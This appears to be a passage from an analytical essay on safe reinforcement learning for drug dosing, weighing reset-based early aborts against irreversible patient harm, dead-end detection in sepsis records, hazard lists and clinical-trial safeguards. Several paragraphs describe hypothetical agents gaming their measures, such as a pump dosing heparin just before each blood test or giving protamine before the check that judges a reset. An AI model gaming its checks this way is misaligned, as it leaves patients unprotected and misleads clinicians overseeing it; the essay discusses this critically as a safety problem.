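When a robot loses a puck, someone puts the same puck back, so the reset repairs the damage and allows more practice. In medicine, a reset brings a new patient, which allows more practice but does not undo the harm to the previous one. The number of resets therefore does not measure safety, since an agent that killed all its patients would need the same number as one that cured them all.

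An agent can sometimes learn by treating the same patient repeatedly. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* (2023) proposes adjusting the dose to each patient's own data instead of learning one policy for everyone. If a dose is slightly too low, the agent can use the result to improve that patient's next dose. The patient who bears the risk may then also benefit, but only if the mistake was small enough to correct.

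### Returning a patient to illness

Leave No Trace rewards the reset policy for restoring a typical starting state. This makes sense for a puck, but a hospital patient's starting state includes the illness being treated, so fully resetting a patient treated for a blood clot would mean restoring the clot.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain why the starting state is a poor standard for judging side effects in a world that changes by itself. In one of their simulated tasks, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state cannot be restored. An agent penalized for losing the starting state therefore takes the sushi off the belt, even though its own task doesn't require this. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) likewise notes that this standard counts all natural change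 as a side effect. Applied to a patient, it would count healing as a side effect.

One alternative is to penalize the agent for differences between the patient's condition and what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested this kind of penalty on an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent takes the vase off and then puts it back, because an unbroken vase differs from what would have happened without the agent. A medical agent with this penalty could have a reason to undo a successful treatment. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that such an agent would reverse its actions without considering the harm the reversal might cause. That harm can be serious, as the clots after andexanet showed.

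Designers could make health the target instead. But the forward policy and the reset policy would then have the same goal and treatments, so there would be little reason to have both. A fixed threshold would also work badly for the sickest patients. If a patient has only a 60% chance of recovery under the best treatment, a threshold of 90% blocks every treatment.

A more workable target for the heparin pump is to return the patient's aPTT to the therapeutic range. This avoids restoring the illness, but safety then depends on what the aPTT can detect.

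### A good test result in a bleeding patient

Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the reward that two studies of heparin dosing used:

reward = 2 / (1 + e^(60 − aPTT)) − 2 / (1 + e^(100 − aPTT)) − 1

The reward is almost exactly 1, its maximum, at an aPTT of 80 seconds. It is 0 at 60 seconds and about −0.9 at 57. It is practically −1 at both 110 and 200 seconds, so it hardly distinguishes a moderately high result from an extreme one. It also has no term for bleeding, so a patient with a brain haemorrhage and an aPTT of 80 seconds would still produce the maximum reward.

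Serious bleeding can occur without a high aPTT. *Spontaneous ilio-psoas hematomas complicating intensive care unit hospitalizations* (Artzner, Clere-Jehl and colleagues, 2019) reports on 40 patients who bled into muscles near the spine and hip. Of these, 38 had received heparin, but only four had an aPTT above the treatment range in the two days before doctors found the bleeding. Half of the 40 died in intensive care, compared with 22% of patients without this complication.

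These figures don't show that the aPTT is useless. Sixteen of the patients were on low preventive doses, which probably wouldn't raise it much, and the researchers counted it as too high only when it exceeded three times the reference value. They also studied only people who bled, so they could not measure how much a high aPTT increases the risk of bleeding. But the result fits other evidence. *Efficacy and safety of argatroban in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome* found almost no correlation between bleeding and the number of high aPTT results in patients who received heparin while on a lung-support machine (r = 0.13, where 1 is a perfect correlation). *Predictors of intracranial hemorrhage in adult patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* reports that patients on similar machines had an average aPTT within range, and concludes that heparin overdoses probably did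 not cause their brain haemorrhages.

The agent might also learn to produce good test results without controlling the drug. Each aPTT requires a blood sample, so tests are infrequent. Challen and colleagues imagine a pump that gives a pulse of heparin just before each test and leaves the patient poorly protected in between. A reset policy could similarly learn to give protamine shortly before the test used to judge whether the reset succeeded.

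Some harm appears only after treatment has ended. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) used records from 47,144 intensive-care stays to train agents to choose sedatives and painkillers. When the reward covered only pain, the agent favoured actions associated with more deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Adding survival to the reward produced policies associated with fewer deaths. The effects were modest and, because they come from records, may not be causal. Still, an agent whose reward depended only on the patient's pain that day would have no information about these deaths.

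### A threshold that permits ten haemorrhages

Even perfect measurements would not make the threshold safe. Suppose the pump is considering a higher dose of heparin, with these invented probabilities:

| Result of the dose | Probability | Probability of this result followed by a return to range |
|---|---|---|
| aPTT in range | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| aPTT too high | 0.09 | 0.0855 |
| Brain haemorrhage | 0.01 | 0 |

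The antidote restores 95% of the patients whose aPTT is too high. The total chance of return is

0.90 + 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.9855

With a reset reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no discounting, Q_reset equals this probability. It is well above a threshold of 0.9, so the dose is approved. If the pump gives the dose 1,000 times, about ten patients will have a brain haemorrhage. The estimate is correct and the program works as intended, but the threshold allows up to 100 failures per 1,000 uses and doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure.

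A better antidote would make the dose look safer without preventing any haemorrhages. If protamine worked every time, the chance of return would rise to 0.99, but there would still be ten haemorrhages per 1,000 uses.

A stricter threshold can also select the wrong dose. Suppose another dose never causes a haemorrhage but raises the aPTT too far in 40% of patients. With the same antidote, its chance of return is 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.98. A threshold of 0.983 would block this dose and allow the one that causes haemorrhages. At worst, the blocked dose would leave about 20 patients in 1,000 with a high aPTT until the heparin wore off.

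The error comes from treating all failed resets as equally bad. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent penalised this way has no reason to prefer breaking one vase to breaking a hundred. They propose penalising the agent according to how many future states it makes harder to reach. Suppose a patient has four possible futures: living independently, living with help, needing nursing care, and death. A stroke that rules out the first two would have a penalty of 2/4, and death would have a penalty of 3/4.

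This measure separates severe harms from mild ones, but the penalty depends on how the designers divide up the possible futures. If they split independent living into ten levels, the penalty for the same stroke rises to 11/13, or about 0.85. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that measures like this still require someone to judge which effects matter.

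Doctors could supply that judgement directly. If they considered a haemorrhage 100 times as bad as an uncorrected aPTT, the first dose would have an expected harm of 0.01 × 100 + 0.0045 × 1, or about 1.0, and the second would have 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, making the second clearly better. But the calculation now compares expected harms, and uses the reset policy only for the chance that the antidote will work.

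### What it costs to find the safe limit

The pump in this example is given the probabilities. A real pump would have to learn the risk of haemorrhage from its own accidents, as a Leave No Trace agent does. Before the first haemorrhage, the pump's data might show an aPTT in range after 91% of uses and too high after 9%. Its estimate of the chance of return would then be 0.9955, higher than the true value. Using several networks would not help, because they would all learn from the same patients, none of whom had bled.

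Suppose the pump has given the dose to 300 patients without a haemorrhage. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. The 300 successes therefore give 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 1%, which still allows up to about ten haemorrhages per 1,000 patients.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three, a shortcut that drug-safety specialists use. If none of *n* patients has a certain side effect, the upper limit for its risk is about 3/n. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 patients without a haemorrhage. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if only 30 of the first 300 patients had kidney failure, the limit for people with that condition would be about 10%.

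The absence of recorded harm is even weaker evidence of safety if nobody looked for harm properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers checked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A haemorrhage after the pump's last reading would be missing from the data unless someone followed the patient and reported it.

Patients can also suffer the same harm for reasons other than the treatment. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to study 1,250 people who received an inhaled painkiller. If none of them developed liver problems, the upper limit on the estimated rate would be 2.4 cases per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases regardless of the painkiller, so they included patients on other treatments for comparison.

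The heparin pump would need a comparison group too, because some patients might have a brain haemorrhage at any dose. Suppose the risk is 1% at the higher dose and 0.5% at the usual dose. A study would need about 4,700 patients on each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, by a standard calculation. About 47 patients on the higher dose and 23 on the usual dose would have a haemorrhage.

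Any test of the higher dose on people would expose some of them to its risk. The pump's ability to reverse a high aPTT does not reduce the number of haemorrhages needed to discover the danger. It could even make the danger harder to detect by leading the pump to try many doses, each on too few patients to reveal a rare harm.

### When waiting is dangerous

Aborting early is safe only if doing nothing is safe, as it is for a robot arm beside a stationary puck. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not safe in tasks that need continuous control. If a program driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash.

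A patient can also deteriorate without treatment. The classic evidence for heparin comes from Barritt and Jordan (1960), who studied pulmonary embolism, in which a clot blocks an artery in the lungs. They drew a card to decide whether each patient in their Bristol trial would receive heparin and a longer-acting blood thinner. After 35 patients, the results were:

| | No blood thinners | Blood thinners |
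|---|---|---|
| Patients | 19 | 16 |
| Died of pulmonary embolism | 5 | 0 |
| Had another embolism and survived | 5 | 0 |

Barritt and Jordan decided they could not continue to leave patients untreated, so they gave blood thinners to everyone who joined later. None of the 54 patients they eventually treated died of an embolism. One died of pneumonia and a bleeding ulcer after poor supervision let the longer-acting drug build up too far. The trial was small, and the doctors diagnosed embolism without modern scans, so the 26% death rate may not apply to the milder cases that doctors can now detect. The trial still shows how dangerous withholding treatment can be.

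A fixed threshold can therefore lead to the more dangerous option. Suppose a patient has an 88% chance of avoiding permanent harm with a dose of heparin and a 74% chance without treatment, which is the share of untreated patients in the trial who survived. A threshold of 0.9 blocks the heparin. If the program applied the same threshold to waiting, it would block that too and leave the agent with no permitted choice. It is more sensible to compare the two chances and give the heparin.

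Delay may also be harmful. *The Effect of Early Anticoagulation Therapy in Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Riaz, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.3% of patients died in hospital after early treatment and 17.0% after delayed treatment. This is weak evidence that delay is harmful, because the patients who waited longer had lower blood pressure and less oxygen in their blood when they arrived. The paper also defines delayed treatment inconsistently, as more than two hours in one place and more than four in another.

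Patients are often underdosed even when doctors treat them promptly. In *The Thromboembolism Heparinization and AntithrombiN Observational Study (THANOS-1)*, 69 patients with pulmonary embolism received only ordinary heparin for their first 24 hours, and 12 of them never reached the treatment range in that time. Because an aPTT below 60 seconds can lead to more clotting and one above 85 seconds to bleeding, according to *Impact of time in therapeutic range (TTR) within the first 72 h*, the pump has no harmless default dose.

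Learning the danger of waiting from hospital records would be hard, because doctors rarely leave seriously ill patients untreated. Riachi and colleagues describe an agent trained on sepsis records that recommended less treatment for the sickest patients. Its reward penalized organ failure, so very ill patients earned low scores even when they were treated well. The records contained no similar patients who went untreated, so the agent could not learn that these patients would have done worse without treatment.

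### Where early aborts could still help

These objections are strongest against a pump that explores freely and relies on reversal for its safety. Early aborts are easier to defend if doctors fix the permitted doses in advance, using evidence from earlier patients, and the agent adjusts the dose only within those limits. An early abort would then be an additional safeguard for when the agent predicted that it would lose control of a measurement.

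A program could safely learn to adjust a drug's dose by trial and error only if the drug's effects were short, the relevant measurements were frequent, and doctors could counter an error before it did permanent harm. Norepinephrine for septic shock comes close to meeting these conditions. Its effect fades within minutes after the infusion stops, and a sensor in an artery can measure blood pressure continuously. If a small change in dose raised the pressure too far, the program could reverse the change almost at once. It would still need a lower limit on the dose, because stopping the drug can make the pressure fall dangerously.

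Heparin is a weaker example of irreversible harm. *Nebulized heparin is associated with fewer days of mechanical ventilation* describes a trial patient whose aPTT rose above 150 seconds for three days. It came down after doctors temporarily stopped the inhaled heparin, and the researchers attributed no blood loss in the trial to the drug. This shows that a very high aPTT can be reversible, but one patient is little evidence about the risk, and three days is a long time to be in danger of bleeding.

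Challen and colleagues suggest that insulin pumps and ventilators could be automated. An insulin pump can receive frequent blood-sugar readings, but insulin has no antidote. A ventilator's settings can change in seconds, and a finger sensor can track blood oxygen continuously. But Challen and colleagues also imagine a ventilator that keeps oxygen levels high in ways that slowly damage the lungs. An early abort based on oxygen would not prevent this damage, so doctors would also need to limit the pressure and volume of each breath.

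The agent should not have to experiment on patients to learn what to do after an abort. Eysenbach and colleagues mention a navigation system by Richter and Roy that switches to a safety policy written by its designers. A hospital could switch to its standard treatment protocol and call a doctor. The program would still have to compare the risk of continuing with the risk of switching, because the standard protocol may also be dangerous for some patients.

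With these restrictions, early aborts could reduce the time a patient spends with blood pressure that is too high or too low. The agent would fine-tune a treatment that doctors already consider acceptable, and the fixed limits would provide most of the protection against rare, permanent harm. A dose outside those limits would still need separate evidence that it was safe to try.

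## Whether irreversible decline can be recognised in time

Early aborts, restricted exploration and requests for help all fail if nobody detects the danger while there is still time to act. A Leave No Trace agent learns to detect danger by getting stuck, which a hospital can't allow. But a program might learn the warning signs from the records of the many patients who have already died in hospital, without causing any more deaths.

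Fatemi, Killian and colleagues tried this in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021). Their program looks for treatments to avoid, whereas the AI Clinician looks for the best one. They argue that limited records may be enough to identify a bad treatment even when they aren't enough to identify the best one. Sepsis suits this approach because its treatment can do harm. According to MIT News, too much intravenous fluid in the early hours of severe sepsis can increase the risk of death.

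### States that lead only to death

A medical dead-end is a patient state from which death follows whatever treatment doctors give. It can begin hours or days before the death. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent that enters the dead-end area drifts towards a "death gate". At each step it has a 70% chance of moving one square closer and otherwise stays put, whatever action it chooses, so it may keep choosing actions long after they can change the outcome.

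A patient in a dead-end state dies under every treatment. The opposite is a rescue state, from which some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery. Most patients are in neither state, and even those in a rescue state can die if doctors choose the wrong treatment.

The program learns two Q-values for each treatment. Q_D has a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, so it lies between −1 and 0. Q_R has a reward of +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so it lies between 0 and 1. Neither is discounted, so a death in three days counts as much as one in four hours. This avoids mixing the chance of an outcome with its speed, as Leave No Trace's reset values do.

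With exact values, −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of death after a treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. It has three parts:

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads directly to a dead-end, and F_D is the probability of immediate death. M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best care. A state is a dead-end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

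Every stay ends in either death or recovery, so if both values were exact, Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D and add no information. Because the learned estimates contain errors, the program flags a treatment only when both values look bad.

### Avoiding a treatment in proportion to its danger

Fatemi and colleagues propose a rule called treatment security. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability at least λ, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, a treatment with an 80% chance of leading to either outcome should be chosen at most 20% of the time.

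Nobody can apply this rule directly, because hospital records don't mark where dead-ends begin. But Fatemi and colleagues proved that a policy satisfies it if the probability of choosing each treatment is no higher than 1 + Q_D, the patient's best remaining chance of recovery after that treatment. Here is a made-up example with three treatments:

| Treatment | Dead-end or immediate death | Later death despite best care | Q_D | Highest permitted probability |
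|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | −0.10 | 90% |
| B | 20% | 20% | −0.40 | 60% |
| C | 80% | 5% | −0.85 | 15% |

Treatment B leads to a dead-end or immediate death in 20% of cases. A quarter of the remaining patients die later, which adds another 20% of all cases, so Q_D is −0.40. The security rule would allow B up to 80% of the time, so the limit based on Q_D is stricter than the rule requires.

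The limits don't tell a doctor which treatment to choose. A policy that chose A 25% of the time, B 60% and C 15% would satisfy them, yet about 39% of patients would die, compared with 10% if everyone received A. For very sick patients, the limits can also be impossible to meet. If all three treatments carried an 80% risk of death, each could be chosen at most 20% of the time. That adds up to only 60%, but the probabilities must total 100%. The values are more useful as warnings, which is how the study of real patients used them.

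### Flags in the records of septic patients

Fatemi and colleagues used the Boston database that had been used to train the AI Clinician, with the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and the same four-hour blocks. Of the 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 died. The data covered up to 72 hours per patient, from 24 hours before the presumed start of sepsis to 48 hours after it, according to Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*.

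One set of measurements can't show whether a patient is getting better or worse. A neural network therefore processed 44 variables and the latest treatment, block by block, and compressed this history into 64 numbers that served as the patient's state. It learned this by predicting the next measurements. Two more networks then estimated Q_D and Q_R.

A treatment got a red flag if its Q_D was −0.25 or lower and its Q_R was 0.75 or lower. To decide whether to flag the patient's state, the program applied the same thresholds to the median values of all 25 treatments. These are the results for patients whose records the networks had not seen in training:

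| Hours before the end of the record | State flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors | Treatment flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

The flags became more common as death approached and stayed rare among survivors. But even four hours before death, 78% of the patients who died had no red flag on their state. With looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85, the program flagged nearly 10% of these patients 48 hours before they died, along with 1.5% of survivors.

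Of the patients who died, 89.3% had no flag in their first eight hours. This suggests that most of them could still have been helped when they arrived, although the method misses so many deaths that they may already have been beyond help without being flagged.

Fatemi and colleagues also examined the estimates around each patient's first flag, whether red or yellow (the looser level). They had enough data before and after the flag for 77 survivors and 74 patients who died. The two groups had similar estimates before the flag. Both groups' estimates improved slightly after it, perhaps because doctors changed the treatment. The survivors' estimates then kept improving, while those of the patients who died fell sharply. In both groups, the treatments doctors gave had worse estimated values than the five most secure of the 25 options.

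The paper concludes that better treatments were available, and its introduction states that 12% of the treatments given to dying patients reduced their chances of survival. The evidence for this is weak. Only five of 25 treatments can be among the top five, so some gap is expected, and the estimates are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely used. The program flagged about as many states as treatments 24 hours before death, so many of the flagged treatments probably went to patients whose alternatives mostly looked just as bad.

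### A high risk is not a dead-end

By definition, a dead-end has a Q_D of −1 for every treatment. A red flag requires only a Q_D of −0.25 or lower, which means an estimated risk of death of at least 25%. Fatemi and colleagues proved that some threshold separates dead-ends from all other states, but that threshold could be very close to −1. They chose −0.25 because it gave the best balance of false alarms and missed deaths in their data.

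Using the median weakens the test further. A patient is in a dead-end only if even the best treatment would fail, but a state can be flagged when the estimates for up to 12 of the 25 treatments are above the threshold. The median does reduce the effect of wild estimates for a few treatments.

Survivors provide the clearest check on the red flags, because anyone who recovered cannot have been in a dead-end. About 0.5% of survivors had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 32.6% of the patients who died. In the first-flag comparison, roughly half the patients survived. That suits a flag meant to prompt action while there is still time, but it means the flag can't identify patients who are beyond saving. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as exact dead-ends.

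### One patient, one course of treatment

Deaths are much harder to interpret than recoveries. Suppose 20 patients reach the same state, doctors give all of them high doses of vasopressors, and all 20 die. The state may be a dead-end, or a lower dose might have saved half of them. The records would be the same in either case. Reversibility estimates for robots have a similar weakness, because a robot may never have tried to go back. But a person can test whether a robot is stuck by trying to free it, while doctors can't test whether a different treatment would have saved a patient who has died.

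Some deaths also follow a decision to stop treatment. The study counted the last recorded point as death even if the patient died hours or days later, for example after doctors had disconnected life support. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* includes clinical notes on three patients who died, all with do-not-resuscitate orders. One died shortly after the family asked for comfort care only, and doctors planned to remove another's breathing tube. Fatemi and colleagues take the notes as confirmation that dead-ends exist. But a death after treatment stops can't prove that nothing more would have helped, even though the doctors may well have been right to think so.

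The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends, but doctors also raise doses because a patient is deteriorating. Since the network received the latest doses as part of the patient's state, a flag may partly reflect the doctors' concern.

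Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had very similar organ-failure scores and estimated values before the first flag, so the groups were not inherently different. However, they had aligned the patients at the moment their estimates first crossed a threshold, which would make the earlier estimates similar anyway. The groups could also have differed in something missing from the 44 variables, such as the lung cancer that the rebuilt AI Clinician could not take into account. Fatemi and colleagues suggest adding illnesses from before admission, and they leave the tangled relationship between treatments and outcomes for further work.

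### Treatments that nobody tried

Fatemi and colleagues also argue that finding treatments to avoid is an exponentially smaller problem than finding the best one. A dead-end can lead only to death or another dead-end, so the program can learn a dead-end's value without learning anything about healthier states. But they make this argument for a program that stores a separate value for every treatment in every state and starts them all at −1. They note that such a program treats every untried treatment as if it led to a dead-end.

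Assuming the worst about untried treatments is sensible when a program is choosing a treatment, but it makes a patient look more hopeless than the evidence warrants when the program is judging whether the patient can still be saved. Suppose doctors have tried two of the three possible treatments for patients in a given state, each with a 90% risk of death, and have never tried the third. The third treatment's risk could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the lowest achievable risk is somewhere between 0 and 90%. More deaths under the first two treatments would not narrow that range. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* proposes reporting intervals for actions that the data do not support, which would at least show this uncertainty.

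The networks in the sepsis study did not start at −1, and they extrapolated from treatments that doctors had used. Such networks tend to overrate actions, which makes them miss dead-ends. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi corrected for this with conservative Q-learning in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

They also replaced each treatment's average outcome with the average of its worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. If a treatment has a 5% risk of death, deaths make up half of the worst 10%, so an exact value would fall from −0.05 to −0.5. At a 10% risk, it would reach −1, which under the original method means certain death. This change makes the alarm more sensitive, but it also makes a low value even weaker evidence of a dead-end.

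On 6,188 patients from a newer version of the Boston database, the revised method gave warnings an average of about 10 hours earlier. It also flagged survivors earlier, by a similar margin, so the extra time alone doesn't show that it recognises decline better. The rise in its AUC from 0.66 to 0.79 is better evidence. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Either change alone raised the AUC to about 0.77. Killian and colleagues state that they make no causal claims about the treatments.

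A July 2026 test shows how little these records can support such claims. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) used the standard sepsis data, with 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour blocks. They weighted patients by how likely each one's treatment had been. The weighting should make groups with different treatments alike in other respects if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices and the model of those choices is correct.

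In the test data, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two blocks, or about eight hours, and less alike after that. For fluids alone, with five dose levels, the improvement lasted four blocks. This is partly because 25 treatments allow 625 different sequences over two blocks and 390,625 over four, which leaves too little data for each sequence. Over long periods, two standard ways of limiting extreme weights made the weighted comparison almost the same as the unweighted one, so they only appeared to solve the problem.

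Spear and colleagues conclude that either the existing studies have a high risk of bias or the test fails over long sequences, and that in both cases the studies can't be considered statistically robust. They did not test the dead-end method, which doesn't use these weights. But that method could still be affected by hidden confounding, because it learns from the same kind of data and the weights don't cause the confounding.

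### Hazards that doctors name in advance

Doctors already know that some decisions are dangerous, so a program need not discover them from deaths. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, took this route with the AI Clinician. The team, which included three of the system's creators, used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards:

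| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it in this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high pressure in the central veins | Maximum dose of fluid | 37% |

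In the Boston records, doctors had made one of these hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. It did better than the doctors on three of the hazards and did not differ significantly from them on the one listed third in the table. Retraining it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure found by trial and error, reduced the number to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors had made.

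That is a modest improvement for a system that had been explicitly penalised for these four mistakes. A program could block all four, but a penalty allows exceptions. For example, some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. The system can make such exceptions correctly only if its data identify these patients.

The doctors' figure may also overstate their mistakes. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well, which may have been reasonable. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but acknowledge that some end-of-life patients remained. They did not examine whether the hazardous decisions led to worse outcomes, so the 12% reduction is not evidence that the modified system would save lives.

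A list of hazards still has an important advantage over learned dead-ends, because doctors can justify each item from physiology and earlier research, and correct it if it is wrong, without first working out why particular patients in a database died. But a list can be incomplete. The 2022 assessment mentions dangers it left out, such as giving rapid infusions of fluid to patients with heart failure. A patient could also deteriorate slowly under a series of doses that avoided every listed hazard, and the dead-end method tries to detect this kind of decline.

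A hospital could combine fixed limits on known hazards with flags that call a doctor to reassess the patient. Withdrawing treatment because of a red flag would be dangerous, because the patient's death would appear to confirm the flag, and a program trained on the new records would be more likely to flag similar patients. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use their method on its own to deny treatment. Microsoft adds that the research did not study how the flags would affect doctors' care or patients' outcomes over time.

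## How treatments are tried on people without a reset

Researchers can find a possible new treatment in records, and warning flags can alert doctors when a patient deteriorates, but someone still has to be the first to receive the treatment, as with every new drug. A reset lets a robot practise more, repairs the damage from its last attempt and makes its attempts comparable. In a clinical trial, each new volunteer allows another attempt, and randomisation makes the treatments comparable because two large groups formed by chance are alike on average at the start. But a trial can't undo harm to a volunteer, so much of its design aims to limit the damage a treatment can do before anyone notices it.

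### From animals to a first dose

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009) sets out the animal studies that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States have agreed should come before a trial. Researchers try to find out which organs a drug damages, at what dose the damage begins and, where appropriate, whether it is reversible. In the usual single-dose study, they examine 20 rodents from each dose group the day after dosing and ten more from selected groups after two weeks. Damage that appears in the first set but not in the second has probably healed. Like a Leave No Trace agent, the researchers learn about irreversible harm by causing it, but they do so in animals.

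The first human dose depends on the highest dose that caused no significant increase in harm in those animals. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) recommends converting that dose to an equivalent human dose, usually by body surface area, and dividing by at least 10. If the dose in rats corresponds to 200 mg in an adult, the first volunteer should get no more than 20 mg. The margin is there because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and because animals can't report some harms, such as a severe headache.

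FDA slides list severe, irreversible or unmonitorable harm as reasons for a larger margin. Such harm can also change which animal the calculation is based on. In one case the FDA describes, the drug's action made rats the more relevant species, but the calculation used dogs because they had developed heart damage that doctors could not have monitored in people.

A very low dose is not always the safest choice for someone who is ill. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) notes that a starting dose far below the one expected to work may be inappropriate for some patients, because their disease continues while they take it.

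### Higher doses if the harm can be undone

Regulators use reversibility much as Leave No Trace does, to decide how far an experiment may go. If researchers expect any relevant toxicity from the animal studies to be "monitorable and reversible in humans", the M3 guideline lets them raise a volunteer's exposure, the amount of drug in the blood over time, to half the level that was harmless in the more sensitive species in a single-dose trial. In one type of trial lasting up to 14 days, they may exceed the normal ceiling if the volunteers have had no adverse effects and the expected toxicity is also of low severity. The European Medicines Agency's *M3 (R2)*, a set of questions and answers on the guideline, adds that the severity of the disease matters.

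These conditions are stricter than an early abort in two ways. Doctors must be able to see the harm coming as well as reverse it. The test also applies to each relevant toxicity, whereas a reset value averages over everything that might happen. The hypothetical heparin dose that passed a threshold of 0.9 would fail this test, because a brain haemorrhage is irreversible even if it is rare. But regulators can apply the test only to harms that animal studies revealed or someone has thought of.

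Monitoring also affects how quickly the dose can rise. When researchers set the size of each dose increase, the European Medicines Agency advises them to consider how reliably they can detect a problem before serious or irreversible effects develop. If a small increase in dose causes a large increase in effect, the steps should be smaller. For drugs given into a vein, the agency suggests that a slow infusion may be better than a single injection because staff can stop it partway, which is probably the closest thing in a drug trial to an early abort.

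### One volunteer before the rest

Researchers normally give each new dose to one volunteer and review the results before treating the rest of the group, a practice called sentinel dosing. Suppose six people are due to receive a dose that causes a rapid, serious reaction in 90% of people. Treating all six at once would harm 5.4 of them on average. Treating one first, and stopping if that person reacts, reduces the average to 1.35. If the risk is 10%, the average falls only from 0.60 to 0.55, because the first volunteer usually won't react and the other five will then be treated.

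Sentinel dosing thus protects the group against common, fast reactions. The wait has to be long enough for the particular drug, and some harm appears later than planned. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of a trial that requires 48 hours of safety data before moving to the next dose, but where a significant reaction occurs after seven days. Researchers should therefore review the data from all earlier groups again before each new dose, not just the data from the latest one.

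In *Practical risk management in early phase clinical trials*, Coates, Täubel and Lorch (2018) call stopping rules essential to managing these risks, and European guidance requires them. In a trial on healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same group. If a dose triggers a rule against going higher, researchers may not give that dose again. A Leave No Trace agent, by contrast, continues training after each hard reset.

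A harm too rare to have appeared yet cannot trigger a stopping rule. Researchers therefore run larger trials afterward, which expose more people to the same risk.

Before a trial moves to its next stage, a safety committee reviews the data to decide whether the evidence justifies continuing, and it must put its conclusions in writing. The people running a trial may be too eager to finish it, and the European Medicines Agency recommends considering committee members from outside the study. It also says that emergency equipment, trained staff and any specific antidote should be available, although an antidote may not repair the harm.

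Consent lets people decide whether to accept the risks of a trial whose benefits may go mainly to later patients, though it does not make the treatment less dangerous. They can withdraw if they change their minds. People in a trial of an exploring agent would need to know that it might choose a treatment partly to learn from the result. Many patients with septic shock are too ill to decide whether to take part.

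### Washing out a treatment

The nearest medical equivalent of a reset is the washout period in a crossover trial. Each participant receives both treatments in random order, with this gap between them so that the first can wear off. Comparing each person with themselves removes many of the differences between individuals, so the trial needs fewer participants.

The length of the gap depends partly on the drug's half-life, the time it takes for half the drug to leave the body. For one type of trial with repeated tiny doses, the European Medicines Agency's M3 guideline specifies at least six half-lives between doses, after which about 1.6% of the drug remains. Six half-lives is about three hours for heparin, which has a half-life of about 30 minutes, but 18 weeks for a drug with a half-life of three weeks.

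A drug's effects can last after it has left the body. Aspirin leaves the blood within hours, but it permanently disables platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, and the body takes about ten days to replace them. A washout based only on aspirin's half-life would be far too short.

The illness also has to return to roughly its earlier state. Someone with stable asthma may be in much the same condition after a month without the trial drug. A patient with sepsis will have recovered, deteriorated or died, and if an antibiotic cures the infection, there is nothing left for a second treatment to treat. Crossover trials therefore suit conditions that change slowly and treatments whose effects wear off. Even in a stable disease, a washout may leave patients without effective treatment for a time.

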